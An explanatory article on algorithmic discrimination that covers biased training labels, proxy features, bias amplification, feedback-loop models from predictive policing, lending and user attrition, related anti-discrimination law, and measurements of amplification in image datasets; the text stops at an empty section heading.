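# Algorithmic discrimination from biased training data and feedback loops

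## What biased data and feedback loops are

Algorithmic discrimination is the unfair treatment of a group of people through a system that automatically scores, ranks or selects them. It can happen without anyone intending it. Most of these systems now use machine learning, in which engineers give a program many past cases and the program finds a rule that fits them. If the past cases contain a difference between men and women, the rule will usually reproduce it. If the system's own decisions then supply the next set of cases, the difference can last or grow long after its original cause has gone.

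The current debate owes a lot to two works of the mid-2010s. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay published in the California Law Review in 2016, explained how "data mining" could give an employer discriminatory results that nobody had chosen, and why American law would struggle with them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil discussed the draft that October in a post on her blog, mathbabe, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), and said bluntly that existing law was not equipped for the problem. Her own book, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), explained the feedback loop to general readers. A passage in LitCharts' study guide to the book reads, "The policing itself spawns new data, which justifies more policing."

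### Learning from past hires

Suppose a company has records of 200 past applicants for the same job, 100 men and 100 women, all equally able. Each record contains some facts from the applicant's CV, called features, and a label, the recorded answer that the system learns to predict. Here the label is whether a manager hired the applicant. These records are the training data. Training searches for weights on the features that give high scores to applicants labelled "hired" and low scores to the rest. The company then uses these weights to score new applicants and hires everyone above a cutoff.

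Suppose the managers favored men, hiring 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 equally able women. Men would be 60% of the hires but only 50% of the applicants. This gap is a skew, meaning a difference between groups measured against a stated baseline. The baseline matters because if men had been 60% of the applicants, the same hires would show no skew.

The training procedure cannot detect unfairness in the managers' past decisions. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) made this point to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, or rated disabled staff lower than colleagues who did the same work, the model is trained to reproduce those judgments as if they were correct.

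Besides being discriminatory, a label can be a poor proxy, meaning a measured quantity that stands in badly for the one that matters. No database records who is a "good employee", so somebody has to choose a substitute, such as sales or still being with the firm after two years. Reasonable people will choose differently, and each choice can favour a different group. If women leave sooner because the firm offers poor parental leave, the two-year label marks them as worse workers even though every entry is correct. The same problem arises when medical spending is used to measure illness or arrests are used to measure crime.

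Faulty labels are hard to detect by checking a system's predictions against the recorded data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, includes experiments with artificial populations of 100,000 people, to which Baumann and his co-authors added one fault at a time. When they made the label understate one group's true outcomes, the system's scores for that group still matched the recorded label but diverged from the true outcomes.

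Data can also be skewed because some groups hardly appear in it. An employer that seldom recruited older people has few examples of older people who excelled. If those few had different credentials from the successful younger staff, Barocas and Selbst warned, the system is unlikely to learn to value those credentials. But underrepresentation doesn't always cause harm. When Baumann and his co-authors randomly removed members of one group from data on an artificial population, accuracy and all their fairness measures stayed the same until almost none of the group remained. A gap appeared when they removed members selectively, leaving mainly the poorer ones. These results are consistent with Barocas and Selbst's warning because the same qualities led to success in both groups of the artificial population, whereas the successful older and younger workers had different credentials.

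It therefore matters which fault is present. Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the phrase "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone fix them. They list six categories, some of which arise after data collection, when engineers build or deploy the model. Even complete and accurate records can differ between groups, because past treatment left the groups with different incomes or schooling. Baumann calls this historical bias, and better record-keeping won't remove it.

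### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the sex column may not remove the bias, because other columns can be correlated with sex. Suppose one column shows whether an applicant lists a football club, as 75 of the men and 25 of the women do. The managers never cared about football, but they hired 55 of the 100 people with a club (45 men and 10 women) and 45 of the 100 without one (15 men and 30 women). Since all the applicants were equally able, the club is the only remaining column that helps to predict who got the job. The system therefore gives club members a score of 55% and everyone else 45%. If 200 similar people apply and the cutoff is 50%, it hires all 75 men and 25 women who list a club and rejects everyone else.

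The club has become a proxy for sex, though no one picked it for that purpose. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for information about a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, that other columns in the data duplicate. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that if the intuitive proxies are removed, a system will use less intuitive ones for as long as the characteristic itself helps prediction.

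Some proxies are harder to judge because they are also useful in their own right. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a firm that predicted staff turnover and found that commuting distance was among its best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance can also track race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful a feature must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

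Deleting the group column sometimes works. In one of Baumann's experiments, the recorded label was unfair to one group, but the remaining features were unrelated to group membership. A model that ignored the group column showed no skew on any of his measures. In the hiring example, club membership would be unrelated to gender if equal numbers of men and women listed a club, but the features in real CVs are seldom unrelated to gender.

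The invented company has also turned a loose habit into a fixed rule. When managers chose, a woman without a football club had a 40% chance of getting the job, and a manager who thought the habit unfair could ignore it. Now she has no chance, either there or at any other firm that buys the software. According to the Los Angeles Times (2016), O'Neil identifies this kind of scale as one of three features of the most dangerous algorithms, along with secrecy and the capacity to do harm.

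### Reproduction, amplification and feedback

The company's figures show the difference between three claims that people often confuse. Men were 60% of the hires in the training data. If the company had kept the sex column and drawn lots, giving each man a 60% chance and each woman a 40% chance, the system would have reproduced this skew, and men would have made up about 60% of the new hires too.

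It actually hired 75% men. This is bias amplification, which means the output is more skewed than the data behind it. The cutoff alone caused the amplification, without any later round of data, because it turned a ten-point difference in scores into hiring everyone in one group and no one in the other.

A feedback loop begins when the company adds these decisions to its records and retrains the system. In the combined records, 155 of 200 club members got the job (77.5%), compared with 45 of 200 others (22.5%). The gap has grown from 10 points to 55, although no one has learned anything new about who can do the work. If the next applicants resemble the last, 75% of the retrained system's hires will again be men, so the loop will have entrenched the skew without enlarging it. But if people hear about the skew and the next applicants are 60 women and 113 men, about 85 of the men and 15 of the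 women will list a club, and men will make up 85% of the hires.

Comparing the output with the training data can establish amplification but not a feedback loop, because the rise from 75% to 85% might have come from layoffs at a nearby factory that employed mostly men. To establish a loop, an investigator has to show that the system's own decisions changed the later data, ideally by running a second copy whose decisions never enter the records.

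### Open and closed loops

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow their terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of connected processes that change over time. In an open loop, the process runs one way, from a person to recorded facts about them, then to a model's prediction and a decision. In a closed loop, the decision also changes something earlier in that chain. Retraining a model on new data does not by itself close the loop. If a lender could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, its records would grow with each round, but its decisions would not influence them. Real lenders can only see whether the people they lent to repaid, a limitation known as selective labels.

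Baumann's thesis, which reprints the paper, sorts feedback loops into five types by the part of the chain that the decision affects. He and his colleagues checked the scheme against 27 papers on the subject, and every example fit.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | What can become skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them | Which groups appear in the data |
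| Individual | What the person is really like | A news feed shifts its readers' opinions | Real differences between groups |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | How well the record fits the person |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring system gets performance records only for people the firm hired | Which groups appear in the data |
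| Outcome | The result that the system set out to predict | A "risky" borrower pays a higher interest rate and defaults because of it | How well the label fits the person |

Several feedback loops can run at once. The invented company had two, since its choices went into the training data and women stopped applying. Some loops involve deliberate reactions by people, which Pagan and colleagues call "adversarial" without implying malice. For example, an applicant who learns a college's admission rule may study harder, which changes the applicant, or just practise for the test, which changes only their record.

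A feedback loop can either introduce bias or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a single video to 1,000 users from two groups of almost equal size, one of them more interested in it on average (0.7 against 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, where it stayed, so the loop had created an imbalance. In another run the two groups were equally interested, but the records understated one group's interest by 0.2. Each recommendation added new, accurate information about what people liked, and after 50,000 steps the error was close to zero.

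Both results depend on the simulation's assumptions about newcomers and the accuracy of new information, so they are little evidence of how often real platforms behave in either way. They do show that a feedback loop does not necessarily increase a skew. Engineers call a loop positive if it enlarges a difference and negative if it shrinks one, whether or not the result is desirable. A positive loop may level off, but a runaway loop continues until one group or place receives nearly everything.

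### Direct and indirect discrimination

A statistical skew is not unlawful in itself. European Union law recognises two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

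The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment, which usually depends on intent, and disparate impact, which does not. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* According to LexBlog, the company required workers to pass intelligence tests and hold high school diplomas. The Court found that these requirements effectively excluded African Americans without a genuine business need, and so violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination.

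A Title VII claim of disparate impact has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The football-club rule, which never mentions sex, would most naturally be challenged in court as disparate impact.

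Barocas and Selbst identify a weakness in the business necessity defense. A practice can qualify as a business necessity if it predicts how employees will perform, and machine learning is designed to find predictive correlations. Courts can in principle object to a model that predicts badly, but they have much less reason to object to one that predicts well because the groups really do differ in a trait the job requires, even if earlier discrimination caused the difference. A faulty model can also appear accurate if performance is measured by prejudiced ratings.

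The two American doctrines also conflict when an employer tries to correct discrimination. As Cofone explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, the employer must not consider the protected characteristic if it is to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the system learns from it, instead of withholding columns of data from the system.

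## Mathematical models of how a skew persists or grows

In practice, nobody can observe how much crime police would have found where they did not patrol, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. In a mathematical model, researchers choose the rates of crime and repayment, so they can calculate exactly how much the feedback loop adds to any existing difference. The models are far simpler than any real police force or bank. Researchers have used them mainly to refute plausible guesses, above all that a system with skewed records will correct itself once it has collected enough data.

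### The urn

The standard example comes from Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Predictive policing is the use of past crime records to decide where to send officers. The model has one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds the crime records, with a red ball for each crime in A and a black ball for each crime in B. Every day follows the same steps:

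1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the neighborhood of that color.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds one more ball of that color. If not, the urn stays as it was.

A day spent in A yields no information about B. The assumptions are otherwise favorable to the police, since an officer who visits a neighborhood discovers crime at exactly the true local rate, without prejudice or mistakes. Any distortion must come from the starting records or the feedback loop.

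The first case has equal crime rates and an urn that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because the police used to patrol A more. The next ball added will be red with probability 60%. The expected share of red afterwards is 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101, which is again 60%. The same is true at every later step, so on average the starting skew never changes.

A single run, though, will drift and settle at a random split. Ensign and colleagues apply a known theorem about urns, under which the long-run share follows a beta distribution with the starting numbers of balls as its two parameters. With 60 and 40 balls, roughly two-thirds of runs end with A's share between 55% and 65%. With 6 and 4 balls, that range widens to about 45% to 75%, and with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely.

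In this model, a groundless difference in the records persists but doesn't tend to grow. No amount of patrolling based on the records reveals that the two neighborhoods are the same, but an officer who instead tossed a fair coin each morning to decide where to patrol would soon find out.

### Unequal rates

Now suppose a patrol discovers crime on 6% of visits to A and 5% of visits to B, and the urn starts with 100 balls of each color. Ensign and colleagues' goal is for each neighborhood's share of the police to match its share of the crime. By that standard, A should get 6/11 of the patrols, or 54.5%.

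The simplest way to see what happens is to replace the random draws with their averages. Each day the number of red balls, A, grows by 0.06 times A's share of the urn, and the number of black balls, B, grows by 0.05 times B's share. Dividing one by the other cancels the total number of balls:

dA/dB = (0.06 × A) / (0.05 × B) = 1.2 × A/B

With 100 balls each at the start, the solution is A/100 = (B/100)^1.2. A's count grows as B's count to the power 1.2.

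| Black balls (B) | Red balls (A) | A's share | Patrols so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 249 | 299 | 54.5% | about 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,585 | 61% | about 43,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 million | 86% | about 125 million |

The urn reaches the correct split fairly early, but A's share then keeps growing. Because A has a higher crime rate, each patrol there finds more crime, and those finds bring more patrols. This is a runaway loop in the strict sense. Ensign and colleagues prove that the neighborhood with the higher rate ends up with all the patrols, with probability 1, however small the difference. In their example, the rates are 10% and 11%.

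A's share would also grow very slowly, taking 117 years to reach 61% at one patrol a day. A force that sent out 100 patrols a day would get there in about 14 months. Discarding old records would also speed up the growth, because each new discovery would make up a larger share of the records that remain. In one simulation with figures from Oakland, where each ball had a 1% chance of being removed every round, the busier neighborhood received all the patrols within 1,000 days.

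The neighborhood that eventually dominates can also trail for a very long time. If B starts with 200 balls and A with 100, A takes about 229,000 patrols to catch up in the averaged model, at 6,400 balls each. Until then, most patrols go to B, the neighborhood with less crime, solely because of the old records. Someone who studied such a city for ten years would see a persistent skew and might never see the runaway that the theorem guarantees.

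### Correcting the urn

Let *a* and *b* be the current shares of red and black balls. On a given day, the urn gains a red ball with probability *a* × 0.06 and a black ball with probability *b* × 0.05, so the gains depend on the current shares as well as the crime rates. The correction has to remove that dependence, so that the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio 6 to 5 whatever *a* and *b* are.

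Ensign and colleagues therefore add a step. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the second ball has the other color. The probabilities become:

- new red ball: *a* × 0.06 × *b*
- new black ball: *b* × 0.05 × *a*

Both contain the same factor, *a* × *b*, so new balls now arrive in the ratio 6 to 5. In time they far outnumber the original 200, and A's share settles at 54.5%.

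In practice this means discounting a discovery by how likely the patrol was. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A, the rest go to B, and both neighborhoods have a discovery rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 patrols, 900 visit A and find 45 crimes, while 100 visit B and find 5. The rule discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 4.5 of each on average but wastes most of the data. Keeping every record and dividing it by the probability of its patrol avoids this waste and gives 45/0.9 = 50 for A and 5/0.1 = 50 for B. This method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have long used when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

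The correction works only if every neighborhood has some chance of a patrol, because it can't reweight records that don't exist. It also relies on the generous assumption that discovery rates track true crime rates. If officers search more people per visit in A, they will find more crime there even if the underlying rate is the same, and the corrected urn will settle on the inflated figure. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail when this assumption doesn't hold.

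### Crimes that residents report

Residents also report crime to the police, whether or not an officer is nearby. The extended urn model adds balls each day for reports from both neighborhoods and for crimes the patrol discovers, with separate weights for reports and discoveries.

If crime rates are equal, any weight on reports, however small, eventually brings the split to 50–50 and wipes out the starting skew. If they are unequal, the split settles somewhere between the truth and a complete takeover. The formula in the paper gives these results for the example with 6% and 5%:

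| Weight on reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 54.5% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports can weaken the runaway but not remove it, although the table suggests that the weakening matters more than their wording implies. With equal weights, the remaining error is about two percentage points. The error grows as the true rates move apart. With rates of 10% and 5%, A would settle at 73% instead of the correct 67%.

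All of this assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both places, and that the presence of police doesn't affect how often residents call. In practice, reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in B have stopped calling the police, the reports are also skewed, and giving them more weight makes the skew worse.

### The borrowers a bank never meets

If police don't patrol an area or a lender doesn't make a loan, the records don't show what the patrol would have found or whether the borrower would have repaid. These selective labels can therefore preserve a mistake that began by chance.

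In a simple model, a lender breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. It serves two groups, and in both of them 80% would repay. Its early records cover 1,000 loans to the larger group, of which 800 were repaid, and 10 loans to the smaller group, of which 6 were repaid. A group with a true repayment rate of 80% would produce a result that low about one time in eight. The lender now estimates a 60% repayment rate for the smaller group and stops lending to it. Over the next year it collects many more records on the larger group but no new ones on the smaller, so its 60% estimate stays the same for as long as the policy lasts.

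The error lasts only when the lender underestimates the repayment rate. If all 10 borrowers had repaid, the lender would have been too optimistic, but would have kept lending and soon discovered the true rate. The error also mostly affects the smaller group, because a sample of 1,000 would almost never fall below 70% by chance.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, examined the problem using the score distributions of real American borrowers. Their hypothetical new bank can see applicants' FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in their data, but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. It first lends only to applicants above a cutoff score, trains a model on the results, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70%. They drew 10,000 scores for each starting cutoff so that a shortage of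 data could not explain poor results. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more produced models that were essentially useless for deciding whom to accept. These models accepted equal shares of Black and white applicants, so checking acceptance rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

More lenient starting cutoffs worked nearly perfectly in this example. But with any hard cutoff, the bank learns nothing about some people, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this can leave it stuck with a rule that is too strict. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the data at hand. If the rule starts out too strict and makes no errors about the people it accepts, these methods never loosen it.

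Their solution is to give applicants at every score some chance of acceptance and weight the results by that chance, much as the corrected urn does. The chance can be small, and the selection need not be random. Accepting every hundredth applicant below the cutoff would also work. Computer scientists call this exploration. It costs money, and Kilbertus and colleagues point out that in criminal justice, where full randomization would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, it raises ethical questions that can't be answered mathematically.

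Exploration can also harm the borrower. In the lending model of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a refusal leaves a credit score unchanged, repayment raises it and default lowers it. If repayment raises the score by as much as default lowers it, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone with less than an even chance of repaying.

### When luck corrects itself

Exploration sometimes happens without anyone planning it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker and share what they learn. The firms have no prejudice and want the most skilled candidate. Two groups of workers are identical, but the firms don't know this, and they estimate separately for each group how a candidate's visible characteristics relate to skill. An unlucky early hire can make them underrate one group.

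If each firm chooses between one candidate from each group, the mistake corrects itself. Candidates vary, so sometimes the one from the favored group is weak enough that the firm hires the other candidate, which produces the missing data. The total loss from choosing the wrong person grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of hires, so the loss per hire tends to zero.

The result changes when one group is a minority. With ten or twenty majority candidates for each minority candidate, at least one majority candidate nearly always looks good, so the accidental correction does not happen. Komiyama and Noda prove that, in a version with a single visible characteristic, the probability that the minority remains permanently shut out falls very slowly, if at all, as hiring continues. This requires only a small imbalance. The number of majority candidates per job must exceed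 the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, which is about 10 for a thousand hires and 20 for a million. Komiyama and Noda suggest subsidizing hires from the underrated group until firms have enough data, after which the ordinary variety of candidates is enough to complete the correction.

### Checking fairness with half the answers

Selective labels also make the problem harder to measure. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider a common standard called equality of opportunity, which in lending requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. A lender that tests this on its own borrowers will always find no gap between groups, because everyone in the sample was approved.

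The obvious way to fill in the missing data is to predict how the refused applicants would have behaved. The resulting error in a group's measured repayment rate is the share of the group that the lender refuses, multiplied by the average prediction error for those people. If the lender turns down 60% of a group and underestimates their repayment by 10 points, the group's measured repayment rate comes out 6 points too low. A system required to show a small gap between groups can then reduce the measured gap without changing the real one.

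Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that limits this error, partly by accepting more people from the groups for which its predictions are least certain. They tested it in a simulated lending market where credit scores run from 1 to 10, rising by one after repayment and falling by one after default. Three existing methods with fairness constraints, which were assessed during learning using only accepted applicants, left average approval gaps of 30 to 41 points between equally creditworthy groups. A method optimized only for profit left a gap of 38 points. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points, slightly better than a comparison method that had access to every applicant's true label.

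The new method made less money, growing a starting fund of 1,000 to about 1,250, while the methods with large gaps reached roughly 1,625. In a second simulation, of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation course, no method met the target gap of 5 points, and the new method's gap was 12 points. The supporting theorem requires that anyone who might be refused also had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy, although a variant that rejected the weakest applicants outright still kept the lending gap to 5 points. The starting populations came from real records, but the researchers invented the rules by which people's scores changed.

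### Users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a feedback loop in which users decide whether to stay in the data, unlike the urn and bank models, where the system determines who enters it. People whom the product serves badly stop using it, as non-native speakers do when they give up on a voice assistant. The next version then trains on fewer of them and serves the remaining ones worse.

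In each round, some users stay and a fixed number of new ones arrive from each group. The share of a group that stays falls as the group's average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, rises. The company then retrains its model to minimize average loss over its current users.

In one of their examples, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, but the system must give everybody the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the one they wanted. The best answer is 0, which gives every user a loss of 1. The share of users who stay is assumed to be e to the power of minus the loss, so 37% of each group stays. This result is perfectly fair and would last if nothing disturbed it.

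If chance raises the +1 group to 55% of users, the best answer moves to 0.1. Loss falls to 0.81 for the larger group and rises to 1.21 for the smaller, so 44% of the larger group stays and 30% of the smaller. New arrivals are still split evenly, and once they join, the larger group makes up about 55.5% of users. A small imbalance grows by a factor of about 1.10 each round. Eventually the system gives the larger group exactly what it wants, and hardly anyone in the smaller group stays. Neither group was underrepresented at the start, so the loop creates the whole skew in this model.

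In this calculation, balanced new arrivals dilute the imbalance, while users' reaction to quality increases it. Suppose instead that 86% of users stay when the loss is 1, and that each extra unit of loss drives away only another 4 percentage points. An imbalance then shrinks to 94% of its size each round and dies out. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that a fair balance is unstable if improving the system for one group harms another enough and users are sensitive enough to the difference. They propose training the system to minimize the worst loss that any sizable group might suffer, instead of the average loss.

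### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework for performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they aim to predict. For example, a borrower predicted to be "risky" may be charged a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the least loss on a single population. In the performative setting, each model θ produces its own population, D(θ), so the model that best fits last year's data can perform poorly on the data it causes.

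A model is performatively stable if it has the least loss on the very population it brings about. Retraining such a model returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining arrives at a stable model, and found a condition on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the population can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
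- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.

Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, because deploying and retraining any two different models then multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

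Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one example from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model fits the last outcome perfectly and causes the opposite one, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The paper also gives counterexamples for dropping each of the other two assumptions. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still lists all three as necessary for the guarantee.

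The process can settle without becoming fair, as another of the paper's examples shows when numbers are filled in. Two groups of equal size start with a 70% and a 30% chance of repaying. Each prediction then moves the group's chance further from 50% than it was originally, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. A model trained on the original data predicts 70% and 30%, and using it changes the true figures to 74% and 26%. After a few rounds of retraining, the figures settle at 75% and 25%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 50 and stays there. Because the predictions now match each group's actual repayment rate, an accuracy test would not reveal a problem.

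The model with the least loss differs from the stable model. It would predict 83% and 17%, while the real figures would be 77% and 23%. It exaggerates because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict, and pushing the groups apart reduces the loss by more than the exaggeration adds.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the system's owner learns every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) shows what can happen when the owner doesn't. It describes a population in which everybody would repay a loan and predictions have no effect on anyone. A single feature divides people into two types, 90% and 10% of the population, and the lender can use only models that score the smaller type at least as high as the larger. With full information, retraining leads at once to a model that accepts everyone. If the lender has repayment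 data only from accepted applicants and begins by favoring the smaller type, it sees only borrowers of that type, all of whom repay. Retraining then makes the model favor that type as strongly as the restriction allows, and the other 90% never get a loan. In the paper's lending simulation, adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

### When a loop dampens

Whether a skew shrinks, persists or grows depends largely on how much of it the loop passes on from one round to the next. In the urn with equal crime rates, the loop passes on all of the skew on average, so it persists. In the example of departing users, the loop passes on 110%, so the skew grows. In the repayment example, only a fifth of any departure from the stable point remains after each retraining, so the figures settle quickly.

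A loop is therefore more likely to dampen if it receives information that its own decisions didn't select, or if people react weakly to the system relative to the rate at which new people replace them. It may also dampen if acting on a prediction reduces the thing predicted. The urn model omits this effect because its patrols discover crime but don't deter it. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) describes a model in which police drift toward areas with more reported burglary and can suppress it. If the crime data reach police quickly, large swings in crime die down. With a moderate delay, police keep arriving after the problem has moved, and crime oscillates strongly. With a very long delay, the feedback weakens and the pattern becomes less regular.

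A bank's or police force's own records are often not enough to tell whether it satisfies any of these conditions. The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose for performative prediction requires knowing how sharply repayment rates can change between similar applicants. They note that a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn this from data on accepted applicants alone, and in one experiment they estimate it from a small group accepted at random. Ensign and colleagues' correction requires true discovery rates, which a police force doesn't have.

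The theorems also assume that nothing else changes while the loop runs. Crime moves between neighborhoods for reasons unrelated to patrols, so the neighborhood that is certain to win in the urn model may lose its lead long before 117 years have passed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily. In some scenarios, the racial group that received the most police attention changed between the start and the end.

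## Controlled experiments on models and on the people who use them

A mathematical model shows what a feedback loop could do under chosen assumptions. To see what real software does, researchers train a classifier or a language model on data with a known skew, then count its answers. Much of this work covers a single round of training with no loop, but that round can produce most of the distortion that people later blame on feedback.

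### Why the likeliest label exaggerates

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) start with photographs of women who work in health care. Two-thirds are labeled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. On 300 new photographs of the same kind, a system that always answers "nurse" gets 200 right, while one that answers at random in the training proportions gets only about 167 right, because 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. A system trained for accuracy and required to give its most likely label will therefore always answer "nurse", which raises the share of women labeled "nurse" from two-thirds to 100%.

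When the pictures carry some information, the system should switch to "doctor" only if a picture contains a clue that is more than twice as common among doctors as among nurses. If 60% of the doctors and 40% of the nurses wear a badge, that clue is too weak, and the system still labels everybody "nurse". If 90% of the doctors and 30% of the nurses wear a stethoscope, the clue is strong enough. Among 300 women, 100 of them doctors and 200 nurses, 90 doctors and 60 nurses have a stethoscope, so the system labels 150 women "doctor". Half of its answers are now "doctor", although only a third of the women are doctors, so the skew in the data no longer appears in the output.

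Picking the most likely label amplifies bias only when the input contains little information and the system has to rely on what was common in training.

### Cooking, ovens and keyboards

The best-known measurement comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people or objects involved. In the training photographs of cooking, 67% showed a woman as the cook and 33% a man. The trained system predicted the activity and the cook's gender together, so evidence of cooking could also count as evidence of a woman. On new photographs, it labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time.

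The figures in this result, often quoted as "33% rising to 68%", are the gaps between the women's share and the men's before and after training. The women's share itself rose by about 17 points, though the quotation can sound as if it doubled.

Cooking is also an extreme case. Across the 212 activities that Zhao and colleagues examined, the average shift was 5 percentage points, and 46% of the activities shifted in the direction of their existing skew. The average shift was larger, about 7 points, for activities where at least 70% of the training images showed one gender. Across 66 kinds of object in COCO, a second image collection, the average shift was about 4 points, and two-thirds of the objects were affected.

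Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reexamined the COCO predictions and found three faults in how the earlier team had measured amplification. One was that the measure tracked only positive associations, which matters most when there are more than two groups. Another was that it ignored how common each group was overall. COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the images with an oven, well below their share of the whole collection. The old measure still classed ovens as a male object, so when the trained system linked ovens even more closely with women, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

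The measure's remaining fault was that it combined two different errors. A system can wrongly report a keyboard in an image of a man, or wrongly report a man in an image of a keyboard. The original team had listed keyboards among the objects whose association with men grew, from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two errors separately and found that the system reported keyboards too rarely in images of men. However, it reported a man too often in images with keyboards, 78% of the time against a true 70%. The fault was in the gender prediction, so retraining the keyboard detector would not have addressed it.

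The system was reporting "man" in 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%, so Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff for "man" until the totals matched. By the earlier measure, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the correction designed by Zhao and colleagues had only reduced it to 0.021. For COCO, nearly all of the original finding depended on one badly placed threshold. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the exercise on imSitu, so this doesn't show that its figures would vanish too.

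Wang and Russakovsky's measure separates the influence of gender on the objects a system reports from the influence of objects on the gender it reports. The separation proved useful when they trained systems on images in which they had covered the people, first partly and then completely. The old score nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people's gender made a system more biased. In the new measure, the influence of gender on the reported objects dropped slightly below zero. The influence of the objects on the reported gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the system could only guess a covered person's gender from the objects. Not guessing gender at all would remove that second error, and they doubt that many applications need the guess.

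Later researchers have proposed further measures, and the result can still depend on which one is used. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), a paper on automatic image captions, notes that one established score can be inconsistent depending on the software used to encode the sentences. Wang and Russakovsky found that retraining the same systems from different random starting points barely changed accuracy but often changed amplification a lot. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

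A low score can also be misleading, because all of these measures take the recorded data as the standard. A system that perfectly copied a prejudiced manager would score zero. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although its rates of false alarms were very different for two racial groups. They also tested a language model that fills in blanks. It strongly favored "he" compared with an even split between pronouns, but showed no amplification compared with the actual make-up of the US workforce.

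### What makes amplification larger or smaller

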